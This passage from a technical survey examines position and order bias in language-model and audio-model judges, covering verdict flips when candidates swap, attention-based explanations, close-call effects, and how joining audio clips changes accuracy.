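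One of the seven settings counted is close to a draw. For GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first, the two slots differ by about 12 pairs out of 284 reversals, well within what chance would produce. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the difference is about 45 out of 325, which is more convincing but not large. In the other five settings, the favoured slot gets at least three times as many reversals as the other.

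Putting the article first nearly halves GPT-5-mini's flip rate but raises DeepSeek's from about a third of pairs to more than half, so neither layout lowers the flip rate for every judge.

To check how much of this was noise, the researchers sent each prompt three times for 50 of the articles, using the summaries-first layout. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between passes and DeepSeek changed 4.1%, so noise can explain very little of their flip rates. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%, and its flip rate in the same three passes was between 20.7% and 26.0%. More than half of its flips in that layout could be noise, which would also explain why they split almost evenly between the slots.

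### Why a judge has no fixed primacy or recency

A judge that favours one position under one prompt may not favour it under another, but researchers have often described the preference as a trait of the model. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most judges favour the first position. Gu and colleagues give examples of both preferences, with GPT-4 favouring the first position and ChatGPT the second. These descriptions may be accurate only for the prompts used.

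DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the problem most clearly. With the article first, it chose the first slot twice on about 627 pairs and the second slot twice on 12. With the article last, the counts were 86 and 306. The model therefore showed a primacy bias only when the article came first, even though the articles and summaries were the same in both layouts. A correction estimated with the article first would take votes away from the first slot, which would make the verdicts worse if the article were moved to the end.

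The older results have the same weakness. In a typical chat comparison, the user's question comes before both answers, so the first answer is also next to the question. A judge could prefer that answer because it comes first or because it is next to the question, and an experiment with a single layout isn't enough to determine which.

Judges do not always favour the slot next to the article. Zhang and colleagues put the article first, and all three of their judges leaned towards the second slot, which was further from it. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both experiments, favoured the second slot in both when the article came first. This suggests that the one exception in the table is a real feature of this judge rather than an accident of the sample.

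Even GPT-4o-mini's preference for one slot changes with the prompt's wording. When Zarei and colleagues placed the summaries first in the prompt and forced a choice, GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot in 37.2% of its verdicts. When they offered a tie in an otherwise matching prompt, with the same summaries and layout, that share rose to 59.5%, although the judge declared a tie on only 0.5% of calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini gave the majority of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is compatible with chance. Counting majorities doesn't separate the effects of slot and quality as cleanly as counting reversals does, but the result doesn't support the idea that GPT-4o-mini always prefers the second slot.

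A statement about the direction of order bias is therefore useful only if it specifies the judge, the layout and the exact prompt. Two studies can report opposite biases in the same model and both be right.

### How attention can favour one position

One explanation for these leans starts with the models' architecture. Language models are usually transformers, which process a sequence in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from tokens in the sequence. A causal mask limits this average to the token itself and the tokens before it, so the second answer can draw on the first but not the reverse.

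Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what happens when many such layers follow one another. Take a sequence of three tokens, and suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third token 1, one third token 2 and one third itself. In the second layer it averages the same three positions again, but token 2's vector is now half token 1. Token 1 therefore reaches the third token directly and also through token 2. Repeating the calculation gives these shares in the third token's vector:

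| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Token 1 gains although no single layer gives it any extra attention. Wu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with uneven weights. If $P_t(j)$ is the share of a token's context that traces back to input token $j$ at depth $t$, then as the number of layers grows

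$$P_t(1) \to 1, \qquad P_t(j) \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t \quad \text{for } j>1,$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The second expression shrinks faster for larger $j$, so the limit on a token's influence tightens sooner the later the token comes. The proof relies on the fact that the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. Every indirect path back to the beginning stays open. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the drift towards the start but doesn't stop it.

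Position encodings, which represent where each token is, have the opposite effect. Common methods make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. One subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance from the attention score. Another, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. In a single layer, both methods tend to favour nearby tokens. This helps the second answer, because the judge writes its verdict after reading both. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two effects, and in their experiments position encodings only partly offset the growing weight of early tokens.

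The theorem describes a simplified network with one attention head per layer and nothing between the attention layers. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes later proofs that include residual connections, which carry each token's previous vector forward, and also find a bias towards early positions in deeper layers. A larger problem in applying the theorem to judges is that the token that dominates in the limit is the first in the whole prompt, which usually belongs to the instructions, so both candidates lose influence to it. Deriving a preference for the first candidate also requires assuming that a candidate with more influence on the verdict is more likely to win, but a glaring error with more influence should count against the answer that contains it.

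Neither the causal mask nor a preference for nearby tokens predicts by itself that moving the article will reverse a judge's lean, as it clearly did for DeepSeek-V3.1 in the layout experiment. Summary A comes before summary B in both layouts, so the causal mask should favour A in both, while a preference for nearby tokens should favour B in both because B is closer to the verdict.

Distance from the article might be a better explanation. Summary A is closer to the article when the article comes first, and summary B is closer when it comes last. If nearby text interacts more strongly, the closer summary would be better connected to the article. None of these studies tested this idea, and an obvious weakness is that the other summary is only one summary's length further away, about a tenth of the length of the article.

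### Removing order from the computation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that the causal mask and the position encoding are the only parts of a transformer that depend on token order. To illustrate their effects, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer a question from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that document through the list and compared normal processing with a version that blocked attention between documents. Causal attention generally helped documents far from the end of the prompt, while RoPE, the model's position encoding, generally helped those close to it. Wu and colleagues analyse the same two opposing effects.

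Their method, called PINE, changes both parts without any retraining. With two candidate answers, it works as follows:

1. Tokens in each answer may attend to the other answer in both directions. Within an answer the causal mask remains, because the model still needs to read the words in order.
2. The model calculates how strongly each later piece of text attends to each answer, leaving position encodings out of the calculation.
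3. PINE assigns new positions from these scores, placing the answer with the higher score closer to the text that is attending to it. While an answer is itself being processed, it takes the last position.

None of these steps uses the original order. The researchers prove that if every layer and attention head follows them, swapping the answers can't change the output. This guarantee applies only when the two blocks of text change position but not content. If the label "Assistant A" stays first while the answers swap, the content of each block changes, and the judge could still favor a label.

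On the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of good and bad answers, PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. With PINE, Llama-3-70B-Instruct did better than two versions of GPT-4 from 2024.

An early version of the method replaced position bias with length bias, because it added up the attention that each answer received and so gave longer answers higher scores. The researchers fixed this by dividing each total by the answer's length.

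PINE shows that order effects pass through the mask and the position encoding. In a sense this had to be true, since a model can't respond to order without information about it. The intervention doesn't explain why one judge favours the first slot and another the second, which could easily depend on training. It also requires access to the model's internal computation, so researchers can't use it on a judge they reach only through a commercial interface.

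### Position as a fallback on close calls

Another explanation is that a modest preference for one position can decide the verdict only when the judge rates the two answers as nearly equal. If so, swapping the order should flip verdicts mostly on pairs that are close in quality.

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that position bias is stronger when the two answers are closer in quality. Gu and colleagues also report in their survey that the bias varies with the difference in quality. The 2023 results are consistent with this, since swapping the order rarely changed GPT-4's verdict when one chatbot was plainly weaker.

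Zarei and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their summaries and found little sign of it. They compared how similar the two summaries were when a judge flipped and when it chose the same summary twice. The cosine similarity of text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's overall content, averaged 0.876 for the 3,412 flipped cases and 0.868 for the 6,188 consistent ones. A second measure, which compared graphs of who did what to whom in each summary, averaged 0.375 for the flipped cases and 0.371 for the consistent ones. The embedding difference is statistically detectable in a sample this large, but it is only about 0.11 standard deviations. In three of the eight settings, the flipped pairs were slightly less similar than the consistent ones.

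All the summaries describe the same article at nearly the same length, and they are close to paraphrases of one another. Zarei and colleagues therefore argue that almost every pair, not just a special group of hard ones, gives the judge little to go on. They also argue that the judge chooses by position instead of quality when the prompt requires a winner, which they call a "low-signal fallback".

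The comparison's weak point is that similarity doesn't reliably indicate a small quality gap. Two summaries can match almost word for word while one gets a crucial number wrong, and two very different summaries can be equally good. The similarity measures are still of some use, since pairs that judges called equal in both orders were more similar, by 0.38 standard deviations, than pairs where judges picked a winner in each order. But without human ratings of the summaries, the result can't show whether flips were more common when the real difference in quality was small.

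The average also hides that flipped pairs were more similar than unflipped pairs mainly in the settings with the highest flip rates. In the top three, all above 45%, the difference was 0.017 to 0.020. In the other five, it ranged from −0.003 to 0.007. Even the larger differences are only about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they appear where slot preference is strongest, as one would expect if a strong preference decides the closest pairs first.

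Other results from the same experiment indicate that the judges had coherent preferences on many pairs, whether or not people would share them, so the gaps they perceived between summaries must have varied from pair to pair. The judges chose the same summary in both orders on 47% to 76% of pairs. Zarei and colleagues also examined groups of three summaries of one article where a judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairings. They checked these groups for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random winners would produce a cycle in a quarter of such groups, but the actual rate was never above 1.7%.

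JudgeBench shows more clearly what makes a pair close, because one answer in each pair is correct. Of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for flips, the three that flip most often on this benchmark (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) also agree least with the correct labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agree most and flip least. This connection is partly arithmetic, since a judge that flips under forced choice is wrong in one of the two orders. But Llama flips three times as often on JudgeBench as on chat answers, while Opus flips less often. A proof with a subtle mistake may look as good as a correct one to a judge that can't find the mistake, and obviously worse to a judge that can. Whether a pair is close depends on the difference in quality that the judge perceives, which can be near zero even when one answer is clearly correct.

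Close calls don't fully explain the position bias. Human raters gave the two SummEval summaries equal scores in only 14.7% of their judgments, although they often disagreed about which was better. When shown each pair in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 still chose the second summary both times on 79% of the pairs. A bias that strong can override differences that many readers would notice. It is a fallback only in the sense that a large enough difference in quality could, in principle, outweigh it.

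## Candidate order in audio judges

Candidate order also affects audio judges, and the size of the effect depends heavily on what the judge is comparing. When Manakul and colleagues gave GPT-4o-Audio pairs of spoken chatbot answers, its verdict was the same in both orders for 89.8% of pairs. When they asked it which of two clips contained faster speech, it chose whichever clip came second in both orders for 49.2% of pairs.

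### Order tests in AudioJudge

Manakul and colleagues apply their method, AudioJudge, to two kinds of task. The first concerns a single property of speech: whether a word is pronounced the same way in two recordings, whether both have the same speaker, which is faster, or which has better quality. The second is comparing whole spoken responses. For one set of these comparisons, they took written conversations from Chatbot Arena, removed those unsuited to speech, and converted the rest to audio with a speech synthesiser. For another, SpeakBench, they compiled 82 instructions that require a particular delivery, such as a bedtime story in a whisper, and collected replies from 13 systems.

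All the order tests used separate input and no worked examples. The table omits the two matching tasks because their verdicts are yes or no, rather than a choice between slots.

| Task | Pairs | Question | Order effect in GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken chat answers | 1,000 | Which has better content? | Stable on 89.8%, leans to first |
| Speaking rate | 187 | Which is faster? | Second clip wins twice on 49.2% |
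| English synthetic speech (SOMOS) | 200 | Which has better quality? | Leans to first |
| Mandarin speech in noise (TMHINTQ) | 200 | Which has better quality? | Leans to first |
| Thai synthetic speech (ThaiMOS) | 200 | Which has better quality? | More balanced, stable on under 80% |
| SpeakBench replies | 82 instructions | Which follows the instruction better? | More balanced, stable on under 80% |

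Three versions of Gemini Flash also judged the spoken chat answers. Version 1.5 picked the first slot in both orders on 18.3% of pairs and was stable on 76.6%. Version 2.0 did not reliably favour either slot. Version 2.5 again favoured the first slot but was stable on 87.4% of pairs.

Noise can't explain the speaking-rate result, because a judge with no preference for either position would pick the second clip in both orders on at most 25% of pairs. GPT-4o-Audio was right about speaking rate 46.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for human annotators. If its accuracy was the same in both orders, it was right on at most 44% of the pairs where it chose the same clip both times, which is no better than guessing on a sample this small. It apparently couldn't tell which clip was faster and often chose whichever came second.

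### Order effects and the MOS gap

SOMOS has human ratings that can show whether flips are more common on close pairs, which the summary experiments in text lacked. Manakul and colleagues grouped the SOMOS pairs by their difference in MOS and found that as the difference narrowed, GPT-4o-Audio changed its verdict with the order more often and became less accurate. This fits the idea that position decides the verdict when the candidates are close in quality.

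However, noise would produce a similar trend. The researchers define positional bias here as the share of pairs on which the preference switches, and even an unbiased judge switches more often on close pairs. The judge favoured the first clip on SOMOS as a whole, which suggests that position preference was at least part of the cause. Separate primacy and recency rates for each MOS group would show how much it contributed.

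The SOMOS test also leaves out the hardest cases, since every pair differs by more than one MOS point. Two good modern synthesisers can easily be closer than that, and the trend suggests that candidate order would affect the verdict more in such cases.

### Accuracy in each slot

*PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 5,175 pairs of natural recordings. The pairs cover five attributes: speaking style, rate, emphasis on a particular word, and the speaker's apparent age and gender. The judge must say which clip better follows an instruction, such as a request for a whisper, or declare a tie. A tie is the correct answer for 2,415 pairs, where both clips fit the instruction or neither does. The judges received the clips as separate inputs, labelled "Audio A" and "Audio B".

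The researchers measured each judge's accuracy with the correct clip always first, then with it always second. SpeechJudge had the largest gap, with accuracy averaging 29.4 percentage points higher when the correct clip was second. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B favoured the first position on all five attributes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Audio and Kimi-Audio-7B also had systematic position biases.

The 29.4-point gap understates how much candidate order affects SpeechJudge's verdicts. Both accuracies include ties, which add very little to the gap because neither position is correct. About half of the pairs are ties for every attribute except rate, which has none. On pairs with a winner, the gap was therefore probably between 50 and 60 points. The verdict must have changed on at least that share of these pairs, because a pair can add to the gap only if the judge gets it right in one order and wrong in the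 other.

Six people also rated 250 of the pairs, averaging 79.2% accuracy against 61.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model judge. Jeon and colleagues didn't show the raters the swapped versions, in case they remembered the clips, so the study didn't measure a human order effect to compare with the models'.

### Why SpeechJudge did worst

SpeechJudge was the only one of the five that its developers had trained as a judge, using human preferences about the naturalness of speech. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this training may not transfer well to style, age or emphasis. They offer this as a reason for its low accuracy and consistency, not for its preference for the second slot, but it could also help explain the size of the order effect. Two recordings of real people may sound equally natural even if only one is a whisper. A judge comparing their naturalness would then detect almost no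 difference, and even a modest slot preference could decide the verdict.

Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this idea in *REAL*. They tested SpeechJudge on 400 Chinese pairs from its own naturalness benchmark, with the correct answers balanced between the slots, and it scored 83.0%. Its accuracy in the two slots can therefore differ by at most 34 points (100% in one and 66% in the other). That maximum is well below the 50 to 60 points estimated for the other attributes, although the language and the recordings also differed.

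Naturalness training doesn't remove the lean, though. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked SpeechJudge, which was trained to judge naturalness, to compare the naturalness of two synthetic clips that expressed the same meaning in different words. When it named a winner, it chose the second clip 91.6% of the time, so order still determined most of the verdicts.

Jeon and colleagues may also have strengthened SpeechJudge's lean by following its developers' protocol, which takes a majority vote over ten calls at temperature 1. Voting removes noise but amplifies a consistent preference. If each call had a 70% chance of choosing the second clip, the vote would choose it 85% of the time and the first clip 5% of the time, with ties in the remaining 10%. The other four judges always took the most probable token, which has a similar effect, so voting probably isn't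 why SpeechJudge came last.

### Ties that judges don't declare

Most judges in the same benchmark rarely declared a tie when that was the right answer. The table gives the percentage of true ties that each judge recognised.

| Judge | Style | Emphasis | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.3% | 76.0% | 38.7% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.0% | 19.3% | 35.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
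| SpeechJudge | 1.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 10.7% | 9.0% | 28.7% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.6% | 10.2% | 38.2% | 54.9% |

GPT-4o Audio picked the right clip on 69.0% of the style pairs that had a winner, so it could often detect the style. It still named a winner on nearly every pair where the clips fitted the instruction equally well.

If a judge picks between two equally good whispers by another property of the clips, such as recording quality, the same clip will win in both orders, and the verdict will be wrong but stable. If it picks by position, the verdict will flip when the order is swapped. A judge that declared a tie on every such pair would never flip on them, however strong its position bias. Failing to declare ties can therefore turn a moderate position bias into many order flips.

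Jeon and colleagues report consistency only for all pairs together, so their results don't show how often this happened. The 29.4-point accuracy gap doesn't show it either, because naming either candidate the winner of a tied pair is wrong in both orders. The gap therefore misses almost all of the order effect on tied pairs, which make up nearly half of the benchmark.

### Emotional speech and fine-tuned judges

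Huo and colleagues also measured order effects while testing how judges respond to loudness, wording and emotion. In the emotion test, each pair had one speaker reading the same sentence twice, once neutrally and once in a happy, sad or angry voice. They scored a win for the emotional clip as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then compared the results in the two orders. The last column below gives each judge's slot preference on the pairs with different wording.

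| Judge | Average gap between orders, emotional speech | Slot favoured, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| SQ-LLM | 0.10 | First (56.4%) |
| SpeechJudge | 0.48 | Second (91.6% of verdicts with a winner) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | Second (71.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | Not reported |
| UniSRM | 0.80 | First (64.8%) |

A gap of 0.80 means that UniSRM's verdict changed with the order on at least 80% of pairs. Noise alone can produce an average gap of at most 0.50, so UniSRM and both Gemini models must have had a slot preference. SQ-LLM's small gap doesn't just reflect a habit of declaring ties, since it marked down sad speech more heavily than any other judge. The Gemini models received the clips joined together with one second of silence between them, which may have affected their results.

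SQ-LLM, SpeechJudge and UniSRM are all fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, yet their gaps range from 0.10 to 0.80 and they don't all favour the same slot. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Qwen model favoured the first slot, while SpeechJudge favoured the second. Fine-tuning can apparently change both which slot a judge favours and how strongly, though the judges' prompts also differed.

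Shuffling the candidate order in training data isn't enough to stop a judge from favouring one slot. *UniSRM* (2026) randomised the order of every training pair so that the model wouldn't learn that one slot usually holds the better clip. But if the model can't tell two clips apart, always choosing the first is right half the time, the same as choosing at random, so training on balanced data does little to correct that habit.

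Huo and colleagues averaged the results from both orders before reporting any preference, which cancels a constant bias toward one position. For UniSRM, however, at most a fifth of pairs got the same verdict in both orders, and the conclusions about emotion depend mostly on those pairs.

### Slot counts without a swap

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) reports how often 11 audio judges chose the reply in each position. The judges listened to a conversation in which the user's tone changed, perhaps from happy to frustrated, and then chose between two replies. Each reply addressed a different cause of the change, so the judge had to notice when it happened. The researchers randomised which reply came first but didn't show each pair in both orders.

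DeSTA2.5-Audio chose the first reply 89.4% of the time, Phi-4-Multimodal 80.2% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 71.2%. GPT-4o chose it 61.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 59.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about half the time (52.1%), while GPT-4o-mini slightly favored the second reply, choosing the first 46.2% of the time.

Because the order was random, these shares also indicate how swapping the candidates would have affected the verdicts. DeSTA2.5's primacy rate would have exceeded its recency rate by about 79 points, so its verdict would have flipped on at least 79% of pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference is only 4 points, which is compatible with flips on almost no pairs or on half of them.

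A judge can split its verdicts evenly between the two positions and still be unreliable. With a prompt that told the judges to listen for the change in tone, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 53.9% of the time and DeSTA2.5 50.3%. All 11 judges scored between 48.3% and 54.5%, while people scored between 87.5% and 93.9%. Correcting DeSTA2.5's lean would hardly have helped, because its accuracy gives no sign that it could identify the better reply on the remaining pairs.

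### The order of answer options

Audio models can also favour an answer in a multiple-choice test because of its position. This is related to pairwise position bias, but the model is answering a question rather than comparing two systems' outputs. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six audio models on four-option questions, moving the correct answer to A, B, C and D in turn. Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy shifted by as much as 24 percentage points from its original level. The shifts were about 5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Qwen2.5-Omni models.

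The study shows that audio models can be strongly biased toward certain positions even when they don't have to compare recordings, and that audio training can change this bias. Voxtral-Small-24B had much the same pattern as a text-only model from the same family, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B differed clearly from its text-only counterpart. Removing the letters from the options usually lowered accuracy and didn't reliably reduce the bias, so the labels alone weren't responsible for it.

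Three of the models also appear in Miller and colleagues' study, and their preferences roughly match across the two studies. Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B favoured option A and the first reply, while Voxtral-Small-24B avoided option A and chose the first reply slightly less than half the time. This suggests that a multiple-choice test might help predict which position a judge will favour. But Gemini 2.0 Flash generally preferred option D and had no reliable preference for either position when Manakul and colleagues asked it to compare spoken answers, so the test can't replace swapping the order of the replies.

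Lin and colleagues' remedy doesn't transfer directly to pairwise judging either. They took a majority vote over all 24 orders of the four options, which raised Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on one benchmark from 43.2% to 51.5%. Two candidates have only two orders, so there is no majority if the two verdicts disagree.

### Comparing audio with text

When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of written answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict changed on 3.5% of chat pairs and 2.0% of pairs with an objectively correct answer. In Huo and colleagues' test on emotional speech, its verdict changed on at least 68% of pairs.

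Sound does not explain the whole difference. The written answers differed in content, and in one of the two sets exactly one answer was right. The emotional clips contained the same words from the same speaker, and no rule determines whether a happy reading has better quality than a neutral one. Text judges can be just as unstable when the candidates are similar, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on news summaries.

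When audio judges compare the content of speech, their order effects look much more like those of text judges. GPT-4o-Audio was unstable on 10.2% of the spoken chat pairs, and Norman and colleagues' 17 text judges flipped on an average of 9.9% of written pairs. The models, prompts and conversations differed, so the close match is partly luck. Manakul and colleagues gave GPT-4o-Audio the same conversations as text and as speech, and its accuracy was similar (57.3% and 55.6%), but they reported order tests only for the spoken version.

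Text and audio judges also don't differ consistently in which position they favour. Most of the eight text judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, favoured the second version, while most of the audio judges in Miller and colleagues' study chose the first reply more often. But SpeechJudge favoured the second clip, and GPT-4o-Audio favoured the first or second depending on the task.

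Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice tests come closest to a controlled comparison because they used the same questions with typed and spoken options. Across six models and two audio benchmarks, speaking the questions and options made accuracy vary more between answer positions in seven of the twelve cases and less in the other five.

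## Joining two clips into one recording or sending them separately

In the audio experiments on candidate order, Manakul et al. and Jeon et al. sent each clip as a separate input, while Huo et al. joined the two clips into one recording for the Gemini judges. This choice can change a judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points. It can also raise or lower how often the judge picks the same slot in both orders, depending on the judge and the task.

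### What the model receives

When sending the clips separately, Manakul and colleagues put an introductory sentence before each clip and asked the question after both. When joining them, they asked the judge to analyse "these audio clips" and supplied a single recording. In the joined version, the words "first" and "second" are no longer next to the clips they refer to, and the judge has to find where the first clip ends and the second begins.

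FireRedAudio produces 12.5 vectors per second of audio, so two six-second clips sent separately give the language model two runs of 75 vectors with text between them. Joining the clips with a second of silence gives it one unbroken run of about 163 vectors, about 12 of which represent the silence. The encoder also processes the joined clips in the same window, so the vectors for one clip can depend on the sound of the other.

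Joining two clips can also make a recording too long for some models. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a study of spoken multiple-choice questions, joined each question and its four options into one recording. Some models, including Gemma and Phi 4, accept at most 30 seconds of audio, so the study cut the recordings into chunks of fixed length. Cutting a recording of two long candidates this way could split one of them in the middle.

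Experimenters must also choose what to put between the clips. Huo and colleagues used one second of silence and described the layout in the prompt. Park and colleagues used a 0.6-second tone at 880 Hz. Manakul and colleagues mention pauses and tones, but their released software inserts recordings of synthesised speech, according to its page on the Python package index, PyPI. The multiple-choice study combined spoken labels with fixed pauses.

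Adding silence can change a judge's verdict. When Huo and colleagues added half a second of silence to both ends of one clip, UniSRM's preference for that clip fell to 0.25, where 0.5 is neutral. With a full second at each end, it fell to 0.069. The two Gemini judges stayed close to 0.5, mostly by declaring ties. These tests added silence to only one candidate, but a judge as sensitive as UniSRM might also treat the gap in a joined recording as part of one clip.

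Joined input also requires the model to remember which sound came from which clip. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with four audio models by placing one clip directly after another, with no silence or marker, and asking which sounds the recording contained, which came first, and which clip contained a given sound. Audio-Flamingo-Next identified 96.7% of spoken commands when it heard one clip, but answered only 43.7% of the questions about joined commands correctly. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell much less, from 98.0% to 88.7%. Transcription hardly suffered, with Audio-Flamingo-Next's word error rate rising from 1.68% to 1.86%.

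The questions about two clips are inherently harder, and the study did not test separate inputs, so it can't show that joining caused the whole drop. However, Zhang and colleagues could often recover the right categories from the models' internal states with a simple classifier, even when accuracy was low. The models evidently had the information but failed to use it. A judge with this weakness could detect noise in a joined recording but attribute it to the wrong clip.

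### AudioJudge without worked examples

The cleanest test of joining in AudioJudge uses no worked examples and changes only how GPT-4o-Audio receives the two test clips.

| Task | Separate | Joined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pronunciations match? | 46.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Which clip is faster? | 46.9% | 54.2% | 77.8% |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5% | 64.0% | 83.0% |
| Which has better quality? (SOMOS, English) | 70.5% | 72.5% | 71.0% |
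| Which has better quality? (TMHINTQ, Mandarin) | 70.5% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| Which has better quality? (ThaiMOS, Thai) | 65.5% | 65.5% | 77.5% |

On pronunciation, joining the two clips raised the number of correct answers from 92 to 132 out of 200, which is close to the human result. The gain on speaking rate is also statistically significant, but an accuracy of 54.2% on fewer than 200 pairs is still consistent with guessing. Accuracy on speech quality barely changed.

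The largest gain came on the pronunciation task, which doesn't ask the judge to pick a winner, so it is weak evidence of how joining affects pairwise verdicts. On the four tasks that do ask for a winner, joining added 7.3 points on one, 2.0 points on another and nothing on the other two. The pronunciation task asks a yes/no question, so accuracy also depends on how readily the judge answers yes. If most of the pairs didn't match and joining made the judge say "match" less often, accuracy would rise even if the judge heard no more than before.

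When Manakul and colleagues kept the clips separate but added a correct transcript, accuracy on pronunciation also rose, to 63.0%. Both clips in a pair contain the same word, so the transcript could identify that word but couldn't show whether the pronunciations differed. Identifying the word apparently improved accuracy almost as much as joining the clips did.

### Worked examples and the five strategies

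A worked example is a pair of clips with the correct answer, which the experimenter puts in the prompt before the test pair. Examples can be joined or separate too, and Manakul and colleagues tested five combinations:

- *No Concatenation* keeps every clip separate.
- *Pair Example Concatenation* joins the two clips of each example but keeps the test clips separate.
- *Examples Concatenation* puts all the example clips into one long recording and keeps the test clips separate.
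- *Test Concatenation* keeps the example clips separate and joins the test clips.
- *Examples & Test Concatenation* puts all the example clips into one recording and the test clips into another.

With four examples, GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy was as follows.

| Task | Nothing joined | Each example pair joined | All examples joined | Test clips joined | Examples and test clips joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
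| Pronunciation | 46.5% | 47.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Speaking rate | 53.6% | 52.5% | 46.4% | 63.7% | 55.3% |
| Same speaker | 59.5% | 57.9% | 64.5% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| SOMOS | 68.6% | 64.0% | 63.0% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| TMHINTQ | 63.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| ThaiMOS | 69.5% | 64.0% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 64.0% |
| Average | 60.2% | 58.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 66.9% |

Manakul and colleagues recommend the last strategy with four examples. Most of its advantage comes from joining the test clips, which raised the average from 60.2% to 65.4% without any examples. Adding four joined examples raised it to 66.9%, or about 17 more correct answers out of nearly 1,200. The researchers chose this setting from more than a dozen tried on the same pairs, so such a small gain might not hold on new ones. The average fell with six or eight examples.

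Joining the clips can also lower the score. On the Thai clips, a judge given four separate examples scored 69.5% when the test clips were separate and 55.0% when they were joined, a difference of 29 pairs out of 200.

With joined clips and four examples, GPT-4o-Audio's correlation with the human ranking of speech systems on spoken chat answers was 0.931, up from 0.902 with separate clips and no examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from 0.805 to 0.877. Because both the joining and the examples changed, these results don't show how much joining contributed.

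### Why joining might help

Manakul and colleagues suggest that audio models process a continuous stream better than alternating pieces of audio and text. Joining the clips would remove the switches between audio and text and let the model compare the sounds directly.

A test with pointwise scores offers some support. When GPT-4o-Audio rated one Mandarin clip at a time, joining the four example clips into one recording reduced the mean squared error of its ratings from 3.46 to 1.80. The model had no second candidate to compare, so the benefit must have come from how it used the examples.

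The speech-quality results fit less well with the idea that switching between audio and text generally makes clips harder to compare. GPT-4o-Audio did much better on all three quality datasets when it heard two clips together than when it rated them one at a time, so it was actually comparing them. But it did about equally well whether the clips were joined or separated by text. If switching generally made comparison harder, joining the clips should have helped here too.

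Joining the clips removed the text between them, added a separator, and sent both to the model as one recording. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement on pronunciation.

### The audit by Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues measured order effects as well as accuracy. They gave six judges four tasks in both orders and required a choice between A and B:

- 40 pairs of a clean clip and a noisy one, with noise as strong as the speech
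- 30 pairs of angry and neutral speech, where the angry clip was correct
- 60 pairs of synthetic speech whose MOS differed by at least one point
- 100 speaker comparisons, in which the judge heard a reference clip and chose which of two candidates had the same speaker

All six judges received joined clips. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-Audio also received the clips separately. In the table, $L$ is again the share of pairs on which the same slot won twice (the same-slot rate), and $g$ is the overall accuracy. The last two columns use the earlier formula, $g = L/2 + (1-L)a$, to find $a$, the accuracy on the remaining pairs.

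| Judge and task | $L$ joined | $L$ separate | $g$ joined | $g$ separate | $a$ joined | $a$ separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, noise | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini, emotion | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini, MOS | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 83% | 78% |
| Gemini, speaker | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 96% | none |
| GPT-Audio, noise | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.39 | too few | 22% |
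| GPT-Audio, emotion | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 56% | 25% |
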